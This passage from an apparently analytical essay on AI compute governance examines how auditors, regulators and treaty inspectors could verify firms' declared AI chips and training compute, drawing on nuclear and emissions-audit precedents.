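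Avellar and Grunewald explain that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to consider a wider range of information about each country's nuclear capabilities.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists several ways to look for undeclared AI data centres. Suppliers of specialised equipment could disclose their sales, and satellite or infrared images could reveal suspicious buildings for inspectors to visit. Inspectors could also check declared data centres for hidden rooms during construction.

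Sales records can also reveal chips missing from a firm's declaration. Suppose a firm declares 100,000 chips but suppliers' records show it bought 110,000 over the past two years. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year found in the study, failures would explain only about 1,000 of the missing 10,000. The firm would have to show that it had sold or returned the rest, or that they hadn't arrived.

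This comparison is much weaker for chips bought secretly. Many chips pass through small resellers around the world, and a smuggled chip may appear in the official sales records as someone else's purchase. A declaration could therefore omit smuggled chips and still match the records. Grunewald cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that smugglers probably took more than 100,000 advanced chips into China in 2024.

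Declarations of how firms use their chips have a similar gap. A developer could divide its work among three cloud providers, each supplying 0.4 × 10²⁶ operations. An audit of any one provider would show the developer using well under 10²⁶ operations, although its total is 1.2 × 10²⁶. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers share information to detect such splitting.

An auditor working for the firm has little reason to search for halls the firm hasn't declared, and its contract may not cover such a search. Governments and treaty inspectors are better placed to find them because they can combine satellite images, customs data and tips. The auditor's opinion should therefore state whether it covers only the declared halls. Otherwise a government could mistake it for a statement about the firm's total computing power, much as buyers of carbon credits mistake a check against a methodology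 for proof of a real reduction.

### How well the emissions remedies would carry over

Published work on compute verification contains designs and estimates, but no trial of different ways to pay auditors. Avellar and Grunewald, for instance, based their effectiveness ratings on their own judgement. Evidence on how payment affects auditors comes mainly from pollution audits, so we can apply it to audits of AI chips only by analogy.

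It would be fairly easy to have an authority assign the auditors in export audits. Under Grunewald's proposal, BIS would already accredit the auditors and approve their plans, so it could also decide which auditor visits which importer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that either national regulators or an international body appoint inspectors. These options are equally good only if the national regulator has no stake in the country's compute total. Under a cap, the host state would have such a stake, so letting it appoint the inspectors would replace the client's influence with the state's.

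The exporting state has conflicting interests too. Mondaq describes US policy as a balance between national security and keeping a dominant share of the world market. An agency under pressure to increase sales might prefer auditors who find few problems, though it has less to gain from hiding smuggled chips than the firm that smuggled them.

A common fee pool looks easier for chips than for pollution. Grunewald estimates that inspections would cost $2.5 million a year per million chips, or $2.50 a chip each year. A regulator could collect five years of fees at export by charging $12.50 on a chip that costs about $50,000. Even if inspections cost ten times as much, the charge would be $125. Few companies make these chips, so the regulator would have to collect from far fewer payers than Gujarat's board would.

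Re-inspection is more valuable for AI compute than in carbon markets because the second team can count the same objects. It is also affordable, since rechecking one hall in five at the same price per visit would raise the inspection bill by 20%. Finding a second team that the first auditor's client can't influence is harder. If only three firms have the necessary skills and security clearance, they will repeatedly check one another's work and may learn to go easy on each other. Government or treaty inspectors would be a better choice if they had more staff than BIS has now.

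Ordinary rotation would probably help less, because the client still chooses the next firm. It also gives more people knowledge of the client's facilities, which is a greater concern for an AI developer than for a cement plant. A fixed order set by the authority would work better. If three firms took turns auditing a developer for two years each, none could lose its place by rejecting a declaration. But the developer would know which firm was next, so the authority would still need surprise inspections.

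Liability would be difficult to set. A verifier that approves false credits can buy valid ones to replace them, but an auditor that misses hidden chips can't undo the training of a model on them. An auditor liable for the full value of 1,000 diverted chips would owe $50 million, far more than it could expect to earn from the client. Few firms would accept the work without insurance. Grunewald's proposal instead lets BIS penalise an auditor that fails to carry out its approved plan. This would punish skipped inspections, which are easier to prove than bias, and would spare a careful auditor deceived by fake servers.

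The authority could penalize the firm that made the false declaration by limiting its computing power. If the firm had hidden 10,000 chips for a year, the authority could require it to switch off 10,000 similar chips for a year. This resembles the EU rule that an operator must surrender any missing allowances. The penalty would cancel the firm's gain in computing time, but the firm would keep whatever it had already learned or built.

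Foreign or treaty-body auditors would most directly address the host state's conflict of interest, because the state can't withdraw their accreditation. They are also the hardest to get admitted into the country. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control during the Cold War. The agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on satellites, seismographs and other remote monitoring.

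*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that parties jointly monitor the entrances to data centres to see which chips enter and leave. International inspectors could also install their own cameras inside. The paper rates joint monitoring of entrances as highly feasible within two years, but that doesn't settle whether governments would agree to it.

Foreign auditors would have their own interests, and one from a rival state might exaggerate the number of chips or use the visit to gather secrets. One solution would be to send auditors from both states to the same randomly chosen racks and have them record any disagreement. They could settle a dispute about the number of chips by recounting, but disputes about utilisation or whether two sites were linked would have to be decided by someone both states trusted.
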